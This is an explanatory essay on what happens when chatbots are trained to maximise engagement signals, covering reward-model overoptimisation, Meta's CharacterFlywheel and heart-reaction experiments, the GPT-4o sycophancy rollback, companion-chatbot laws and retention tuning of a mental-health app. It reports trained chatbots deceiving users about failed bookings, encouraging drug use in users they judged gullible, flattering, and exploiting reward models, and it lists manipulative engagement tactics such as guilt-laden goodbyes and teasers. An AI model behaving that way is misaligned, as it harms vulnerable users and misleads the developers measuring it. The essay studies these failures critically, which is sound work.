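*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing how training can produce manipulation. The researchers rewarded a chatbot for user approval instead of conversation length. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its responses the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

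The four situations tested all used conversations of only one or two turns. In one, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges and liked being encouraged. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice on risky decisions and discussions of politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, playing down the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

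In those runs, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that minority, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background details that described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The targeting persisted when the details no longer said that a user was gullible.

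Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

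Standard tests would probably have missed the problem even without the safety data. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model.

Some of this carries over to session length. Whatever the reward is, a chatbot can learn to treat users differently when the conversation contains clues about how they will react. The incentive to target a minority may even be stronger when the reward is session length. Suppose sessions average ten turns, and the chatbot finds a way to keep 2% of users for 500 turns each without affecting the rest. The average almost doubles, to 19.8 turns. Winning the approval of the same 2% can raise the share of positive ratings by at most two percentage points. Chai's logs include conversations this long.

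The particular behaviours may not carry over between rewards for approval and rewards for length. A false booking confirmation pleases the user but ends the conversation, so a reward for length would discourage it. Grabbing the user's arm lengthens a session but annoys people, so training on approval would probably discourage it. Flattery and romance could score well on both. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, which suggests that flattery, at least, is a practical concern.

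The experiment also used only simulated users, and training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two. It is therefore uncertain whether current methods would discover a slow strategy, such as building up a user's attachment over several weeks. A manipulative reply to a goodbye doesn't require a slow strategy, because it can prolong the session within the next few messages.

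### What the law prohibits

Some lawmakers have begun to restrict these tactics directly. Washington State's law on companion chatbots takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), its main restrictions apply if a company knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors. The company must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill's examples include:

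- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently
- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- giving excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic partnership.

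*Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the same restriction in the enacted law and notes that individuals can sue. For adults, the bill doesn't ban the techniques but requires reminders at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

If a chatbot sent "Please don't leave, I need you!" to a child who had said goodbye, the message would clearly fall under the first example. "I want to say one more thing" is a less clear case because it expresses no distress or guilt. It might count as discouraging a break, and the list isn't exhaustive, but the general rule covers only techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The tactic that worked best in the experiments is therefore one of the harder ones to prohibit under this wording. The bill also doesn't regulate how companies train their chatbots, so a company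 could still reward session length if it took reasonable measures against the banned techniques.

Before the bill passed, the Reason Foundation's February testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), argued that the bill's definitions were too vague and that requirements should be objective and testable. That is a fair criticism of "excessive praise", since people disagree about how much praise is too much.

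According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement techniques. California has no comparable ban, but it requires companies to recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors.

China's draft rules of December 2025 required emotional support services to provide a convenient way out and barred them from preventing users from leaving (Zhitong Finance, 2025). When a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. A regulator could test this by saying goodbye and seeing what happened, without deciding whether the reply was emotional. Five agencies issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 July, in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

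## When models exploit errors in predicted engagement

The tactics described so far can make real sessions longer without making them more valuable to the user. Training can also reduce engagement, because a reward model can mispredict how users will react and so misestimate how long real sessions will last.

Suppose a reward model has learned that people tend to answer when a chatbot sounds excited. Training then makes every reply excited, which raises the predicted session length, but users tire of the exclamation marks and leave earlier than before. The chatbot has exploited an error in the prediction. A teaser that draws another message without improving the conversation is a different failure, because the prediction was right.

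An A/B test that measures session length can catch the excited chatbot. It can't catch the teaser, which would look like a success.

### How far to trust a reward model

The 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how prediction errors grow as training continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against them, and tracked the gold scores of its responses.

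The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original, the same quantity that Jaques and colleagues penalised. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

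reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. Both depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the other formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

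For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The following table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration:

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 candidates is barely better than choosing the best of four. The researchers fitted their formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also matched the results when they later tested 60,000.

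Chai's best-of-4 sampling is near the start of such a curve, where a reasonably accurate reward model should still help, as it did in Chai's tests.

Larger reward models and more training data made the eventual decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Larger language models improved less with optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

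Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model drifted, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that behaviour. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They also pointed out that their set-up captured only errors in predicting the labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. For a chatbot trained on session length, the label is whether the user stayed, and the mismatch is any difference between staying and getting value from the conversation.

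### What later work changed

Some training methods learn directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits them well. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so the models evidently had other flaws to exploit.

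A more promising idea is to retrain the reward model as the chatbot changes. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the 2022 study's formula becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

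Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank but didn't disappear, and the gains diminished after three rounds. The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting each round from the original language model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, they often couldn't reverse earlier over-optimisation.

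The amount of data also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and may do harm. For best-of-N, their bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify somewhere between three and ten times as many candidates.

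The formula closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Either way, returns diminish quickly, as they did at Chai. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their formula with human preferences.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings, mostly of summaries, translations and stories. They estimate the benefit of optimisation in advance as

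A√KL + B × KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with −β in place of B. A measures how well the proxy tracks human ratings, and a negative B means the benefit will start to level off. But Choi and colleagues tested the forecast only up to a divergence of 0.10, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. The forecast can therefore indicate that gains will slow, but it can't predict a collapse. When they trained a model, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave for the same divergence.

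### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

These studies measured quality with reward models or paid raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened with real users over 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta. The chatbot plays characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

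Each version went through a similar cycle. Meta collected recent conversations, and annotators compared how engaging the responses were. Meta trained reward models on these comparisons, then used the reward models to train the next version of the chatbot. It then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the current one.

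The tests had two main measures:

- **Engagement breadth** is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the product.
- **Engagement depth** is the average amount of engagement per user during the week, leaving out people who didn't engage at all. The paper's appendix gives the number of messages sent as an example.

Depth isn't the same as session length, since a user can send more messages by having more sessions. It also has the same problem as XiaoIce's averages. Suppose one of four users sends 70 messages over seven days, another sends 10 over two days, and the other two send none. Depth is 40 messages and breadth is 32%. If the second user quits, depth rises to 70 while breadth falls to 25%. Reporting both measures makes this false improvement easier to spot.

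Before each release, Meta also calculated a win rate, the percentage of test prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. It did this separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers. The table lists the deployed versions in order of their win rate on user prompts:

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
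|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and, in a different version, up to 19.4% in depth. Six versions improved on both measures, and for four of them (10, 11, 13 and 14) both increases were statistically significant.

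Version 12 is the clearest example of a chatbot exploiting its reward model. It had the highest win rate on user prompts, yet breadth was flat and depth fell. On internal prompts, the reward model scored it below its predecessor more often than not. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably.

Among the other versions, those with higher win rates tended to have larger gains in breadth. The whole column looks like an over-optimisation curve, with a rise followed by a sudden drop. Eight versions are too few to establish this, especially since Meta changed other things between them. Image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, nearly all of that version's gain.

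The reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on 62.8% of live-chat comparisons from its latest batch of data. On the next batch, from late December, agreement fell to 54.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training the chatbot on prompts from its latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

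### A ceiling on predicted success

After version 12, Meta decided to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, so an unusually high rate now counts as a warning. This makes sense if each round should be a change small enough for the reward model to still score reliably.

The 65% limit is harder to defend. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 scored 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did very well. Strictly enforcing the limit would have blocked both. Meta's other type of reward model, which evaluates both responses together, gave version 14 a win rate of 64.0%, just under the limit, but gave the failed version only 66.8%.

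The disagreement between the two sets of prompts was a more distinctive warning. Version 12's win rates on the two sets differed by 27 points, while the next largest difference was 11 points. Meta now monitors this difference too, though one failure isn't enough to determine how large a difference is dangerous.

### Why Meta stopped short of training on user signals

The main reward in CharacterFlywheel came from annotators, but Meta also trained models to predict what users would do. One of them, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will send another message within ten minutes. Except for the time limit, this is close to Chai's label with K = 1. A user who stops for dinner and then replies counts as having left, but would count as having stayed under a six-hour limit. Other models predicted thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart reactions and written feedback.

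In a small study, p(continue) and the thumbs-up model largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged user signals unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The model learns to score long answers above clarifying questions.
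- **Endings.** Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- **Different kinds of conversation.** Some uses, such as romantic role-play, attract positive signals at different rates from others, such as image generation. The model can predict the signal by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the response.
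- **Earlier turns.** The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

The last two matter more because a chatbot can influence what people talk about. If one kind of conversation reliably scores higher, a chatbot trained over several turns could learn to steer users towards it. Meta trained on one response at a time, which limits this.

Meta kept p(continue) and the thumbs-up model in a more limited role, helping to select training examples. The chatbot generates several responses to a prompt, the reward models help rank them, and the best become training examples if they score highly enough. This gives the chatbot fewer opportunities to learn to exploit the reward models' weaknesses.

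### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

Annotators' preferences are biased too. If people slightly favour responses with emojis, training can turn a few emojis into dozens. Meta therefore monitors what it calls stylistic artefacts, such as response length, lists, emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like". It compares how often each appears in preferred and rejected responses, and checks the chatbot's output after every stage of training. It also removes some comparisons where the two responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model can't rely on these differences.

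One experiment suggests that correcting the reward model isn't enough. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that chatbots imitate the style of earlier turns in a conversation. If those turns contain emojis, the chatbot adds more, even when it isn't rewarded for it. Meta now also cleans the conversations it trains on. But imitation may not fully explain the emojis. The reward model still received cheerful wording, and a chatbot that learns to write more cheerfully may use more emojis as a side effect.

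The same could happen with engagement hooks. If a developer hides teasers from the reward model, the dialogue system might still produce more of them, because the training conversations contain many teasers or because the reward is higher for a breathless style that often includes them.

Padding doesn't seem to explain Meta's gains, because the average response shrank from 67.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) in version 8 to 44.8 in version 15. Meta didn't publish measures of questions or teasers, so it is unclear whether those became more common. The A/B tests also don't show whether the people who sent more messages were glad they did.

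### Training for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team at Meta, had almost the opposite problem when they trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later, and a heart is easier to interpret than another message from the user.

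The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received hearts. They tested it by having it score ten earlier versions of the assistant, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which those versions had actually received hearts. But none of the versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so this correlation, like the Alexa Prize one, came from systems with no particular incentive to exploit the measure.

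Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant with different rewards. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test:

| Weight on hearts | Predicted hearts | Real hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
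| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts went up as intended, especially in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The assistant became more cheerful, and its responses stayed about the same length. But helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, according to the reward model trained on annotators' judgements.

Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version answers each new message of gibberish with another goodbye.

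The assistant learned to say goodbye in the middle of conversations because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a user happy and ready to leave.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. Even if every extra "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. More of the increase probably came from the cheerful tone, or from warm closing messages that don't contain the word "bye".

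Users gave more hearts, as predicted, whereas in Meta's version 12 real engagement fell as the predicted score rose. The increase was smaller than predicted, by 8 percentage points for the moderate version and 5 for the aggressive one, though the margin of error for the moderate version ran from about 1% to 19%. The larger failure was that answers also became less helpful.

Han and colleagues suggested giving credit for hearts only when a response is also helpful, instead of adding the two scores together.

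### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

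Adding a new reward can cause such dilution even if the old reward's weight stays the same. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 in all three versions, but adding 0.3 for hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%.

OpenAI's A/B tests didn't catch the problem, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

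This is weaker causal evidence than Meta's heart experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't publish a test of the thumbs reward alone. But as Nie and colleagues pointed out, the flattery fits the bias towards endings that they described.

### Which way each signal pushes

The signals push chatbots in different directions largely because users give them at different points in a conversation:

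| Signal | When it tends to appear | What training on it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Another message | After any response except the last | Questions, teasers and unfinished answers |
| Heart | After a warm or closing message | Cheerfulness, goodbyes and fewer questions |
| Thumbs-up | After a final answer or a friendly ending | Long answers, agreement and fewer clarifying questions |

The evidence is strongest for hearts, where Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the reward and measured the results. For further messages, the evidence comes mainly from how the label works and from Pang and colleagues' experiment, which provided only weak evidence about questions. Meta's use of p(continue) was too limited to be conclusive.

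Suppose someone asks which documents they need for a visa, and the chatbot could either ask what kind of visa they mean or list the documents for a tourist visa. The question will probably get a reply but no heart reaction. The list is more likely to get a heart or a thumbs-up, and then the user may leave. Rewarding further messages therefore favours the question even if the user has already mentioned a holiday, while rewarding hearts favours the list even if the user might be moving abroad for work.

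Combining the signals, as Meta does when it selects training examples, can offset some of these biases. But a chatbot could score well on both by flattering the user and then asking an unnecessary question. And even if it asks questions and says goodbye at sensible rates overall, it may still ask the holidaymaker a pointless question and say goodbye to someone who needs help.

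## Return visits, satisfaction and finished tasks as targets

Users send further messages, hearts and thumbs-up during a conversation, when a chatbot can influence these signals with each reply. Developers can instead look at what happens afterwards, such as whether users come back, how they rate the conversation, and whether they got what they came for.

These measures can separate sessions that look identical in a turn count, but they have blind spots of their own. Here are some ways the visa conversation could go:

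| What the chatbot does | Turns | User back the next day | Rating that day | Rating after applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all six documents | 1 | No | High | High |
| Names one document per turn | 6 | No | Low | Low |
| Lists all six and promises a tip tomorrow | 1 | Yes | High | High |
| Lists documents for the wrong visa, and the user notices overnight | 1 | Yes | High | Low |
| Leaves out one document, and the consulate rejects the application | 1 | No | High | Low |

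A developer who rewarded next-day visits would end up rewarding the wrong list over the right one. Users asked for a rating on the same day would give full marks to a list that gets the application rejected. The later rating reveals both mistakes, but by then several weeks have passed.

### Why Bing counted sessions

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes a bug that caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show very poor results to some users during an experiment. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Bing's executives judged progress partly by search volume and revenue, so the bug counted as a large improvement by those measures.

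To find a better measure, the researchers split monthly search volume into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

In an A/B test, developers decide how many users see each version, so the number of users can't show which is better. Searches per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted this number to fall, provided that people still completed their tasks. That left sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of how it evaluated experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

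The same split applies to chatbots. Suppose a user visits a chatbot ten times a month, with one question each time, and it answers each question in one turn. A new version gives one piece of information per turn, which stretches the average session to 4.69 turns, and the user cuts back to six visits. Sessions fall by 40%, but total turns rise from 10 to about 28, so a developer who tracked only turns would release the new version.

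Sessions per user is a noisy measure, though, and running a test for longer doesn't help much. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users).

Running a test longer adds users, which normally shrinks the margin of error. But the differences between frequent and occasional visitors also grow, and they grow faster than the average number of visits. At Bing these two effects nearly cancelled out, and the margin of error relative to the average changed by less than 10% over 31 days. To detect a smaller effect, the team had to include more users each day.

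The damage from a bad experience can also outlast the test. In one case, users who ran into a serious bug still hadn't fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later. A week-long test would have missed most of that loss, and reusing those users in another experiment could have distorted its results.

Chatbots can also raise sessions per user without helping anyone. If a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, a chatbot that delays half an answer until the evening turns one session into two. Open loops, such as the promised tip in the visa example, give people a reason to return, and so do notifications. Counting tasks per user would at least avoid counting a split task twice. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred that measure, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

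### Long sessions and frequent visits with Zo

The choice between session length and return visits as targets matters more because long sessions do not reliably lead to more visits. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who talked to Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft ran in North America from 2016 to 2019. They compared the top tenth of users by average session length with the top tenth by number of sessions. People with very long sessions had fewer of them, and people who came back most often had shorter sessions.

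Brinkman and Grudin asked whether designers should discourage long conversations if shorter ones would keep people using the chatbot for longer, but warned that correlations couldn't settle the question. One possible explanation for the correlation is that Zo kept almost no memory of earlier conversations, so someone who had confided in it one evening would find the next day that it remembered nothing.

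The pattern could also be partly a statistical artefact. Suppose two people each have one session of 60 exchanges. One never returns, so their average is 60. The other has nine more sessions of 10 exchanges each, which lowers their average to 15. Ranking people by average session length therefore tends to put those with few sessions at the top, even if long conversations don't drive anyone away.

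The study's comparison of users by motive doesn't show the same trade-off. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40.4 exchanges per session over 10.2 sessions, while those who mainly used its games and other built-in skills averaged 7.5 exchanges over 3.3 sessions. Chai also raised retention by selecting responses to lengthen conversations. How session length relates to return visits probably depends on the product and on why people use it.

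Users who return often don't always mean well, either. Trolls, who wanted to make Zo say something offensive, averaged 4.7 sessions, compared with 4.0 for people who came for ordinary conversation. A few of the most engaged users came back almost daily to try to break the chatbot down psychologically.

People may also return because they are still in distress. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that participants with more symptoms of depression used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental-health topics more regularly from month to month. They may have found these conversations helpful, but retention alone doesn't show whether people return because the support works or because their problem persists.

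### Predicting engagement at Meta

A/B tests take time and users, so Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta built a tool to predict which versions of the company's assistant would do well in them (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026). They trained a classifier on whether a user started a new session within six hours of the previous one ending. A return counts as a success even if the user comes back an hour later to complain that their visa list is wrong, and a user who needs nothing else that day because the assistant fully answered their question counts as a failure.

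The tool gives each new version of the assistant the same 4,832 conversations to continue, and the classifier scores the responses. The researchers average the scores and compare the result with the current version's average. To predict how engagement will change over a real test, a formula combines this difference with other information available before the test, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier.

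Li and colleagues compared these predictions with 489 results from 27 experiments. Each result compares one new version with the version it might replace. The strictest check used 113 results from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula:

| | Classifier score alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Changes predicted | 72 | 75 |
| Correct predictions | 24 | 58 |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
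| F1 score | 34.3% | 81.1% |

(The F1 score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of real changes that the tool predicted. There were 68 statistically significant changes to find.)

Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. In these comparisons, the classifier on its own got the direction wrong in 31 of 32 predictions. A developer who trained a chatbot to maximise this score might therefore have reduced engagement. The researchers withheld the formula's coefficients, so the reason for these errors is unclear.

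When the models belonged to the same tier, the full formula scored 66.7% and the classifier alone 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither made any predictions in the wrong direction. Meta mostly compares models in the same tier, because it uses the tool to choose training checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and system prompts.

Even a perfect score would show only that the tool predicts engagement. Li and colleagues say that engagement is not user welfare, and that tuning an assistant towards their measure could reward needlessly long interactions. They recommend using the tool to decide which versions to test, and basing launch decisions on experiments and human review. But if those experiments also measure engagement, correcting for the difference between engagement and value depends on the reviewers.

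### Next-day return on a mental-health app

The company Slingshot AI uses return visits to choose how its mental-health chatbot, Ash, behaves. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites Ash's prompt without retraining the model. AI agents look for problems in recent conversations and draft new prompts. After clinicians review the drafts, the company tests up to three on real users for about 48 hours. The prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention replaces the current one, unless it makes Ash less safe or more flattering.

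Over eight rounds, the measured gains multiplied to 29.4%. But choosing the best result each time favours prompts that got lucky, so the researchers adjusted every gain towards the average for all 19 prompts they had tested:

adjusted gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average gain (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of the prompts' true effects (1.88 percentage points), and s is the standard error of the individual result. In the first round, the winning prompt had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00 points, so b is about 0.12 and the adjusted gain is 1.63%. The total gain after adjustment was 13.2%, with an uncertainty range of 4.4% to 22.7%. Next-day retention is quick to measure, but it is so noisy that only two of the eight rounds produced a convincing result on their own.

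Zhu and colleagues would rather improve people's symptoms than their attendance. They chose retention because the software records it automatically, whereas questionnaires are a burden and many people stop answering them. They also argue that Ash can't help people who don't come back, and that too few people currently come back. They cite *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026), which links heavier use of Ash to greater improvement in depression.

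The last argument is the weakest, because a correlation between use and improvement doesn't show that making people return more often will help them. People who are improving may have more energy for the app, and motivated people may both use it more and recover faster. Even if the conversations help, a prompt could increase visits without helping people, for example by ending each evening's conversation on a cliffhanger.

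An earlier pilot suggests that use and improvement can be only loosely connected. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they began using Ash. Average symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, and among people who improved, heavier users had larger reductions. But the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders, and the study had no control group, so we can't tell how many would have improved without Ash.

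Use of Ash also fell over time, and only 35% of participants used it at all in the second half of the year, yet the average improvement in depression was about the same at twelve months as at ten weeks. *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, a Hemingway Report newsletter article, interprets the pilot as showing that people stopped using Ash once they felt better. If so, a long-term retention target would count some of Ash's successes as failures. This is less of a problem for next-day retention, since few people recover from depression overnight, but a two-day test can't show whether users are better off a month later.

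The best evidence in the company's favour is that the prompts are very different from the teasers and pleas a sceptic would expect from a retention target. After eight rounds, Ash's instructions were to let users decide how deep a conversation should go, drop a subject when asked, and give practical help with practical problems. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog instead of suggesting that their life is out of control. A prompt called "Honest over agreeable" produced one of the two convincing gains.

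Clinicians and automated checks had already removed some candidates, so it is unclear which one retention alone would have selected. In the fourth round, a prompt meant to shorten replies had acceptable retention, but the check for sycophancy ruled it out because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt.

### Asking users what they thought

Surveys can reveal that someone stayed for an hour and regretted it, which neither session length nor a return visit can show. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a survey lets the reflective self judge what the impulsive self did.

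Most users don't answer satisfaction surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 30% of satisfied users answer the survey but only 10% of dissatisfied users do, there will be 180 good ratings and 40 bad ones, and measured satisfaction will be 82% instead of 60%. If the chatbot annoys half of those 40 people so much that they leave before the survey appears, measured satisfaction rises to 90%, though nobody is happier. A system trained on the survey would learn to drive dissatisfied users away before they could answer.

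Follow-up surveys have a similar problem because people drop out over time. In the Ash pilot, 217 of the 299 participants had usable symptom scores at week six. If people who felt worse were more likely to stop answering, the average improvement would look too large. Hull and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect of missing answers, but the study had already excluded anyone who completed no follow-ups.

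When users are asked to rate a conversation matters as much as who answers. Someone whose chatbot calls their business plan brilliant may give the conversation five stars, but would probably rate it lower six months later, after losing their savings. Immediate approval was also misleading for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, since users in the A/B test liked it. Asking later gives people time to find out whether the advice was good, but fewer of them reply, and those who do may not remember which conversation the question is about. A month's delay also makes it much harder to work out which response influenced the rating.

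YouTube has already changed its targets in a similar way. It once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it shifted its emphasis to watch time, since viewers who feel tricked soon leave. But people can also watch for hours and wish they hadn't, so YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos and trained a model to predict how everyone else would rate them. Although the surveys addressed a weakness of watch time, the recommender system can exploit errors in the predictive model, just as a chatbot exploits errors in a reward model.

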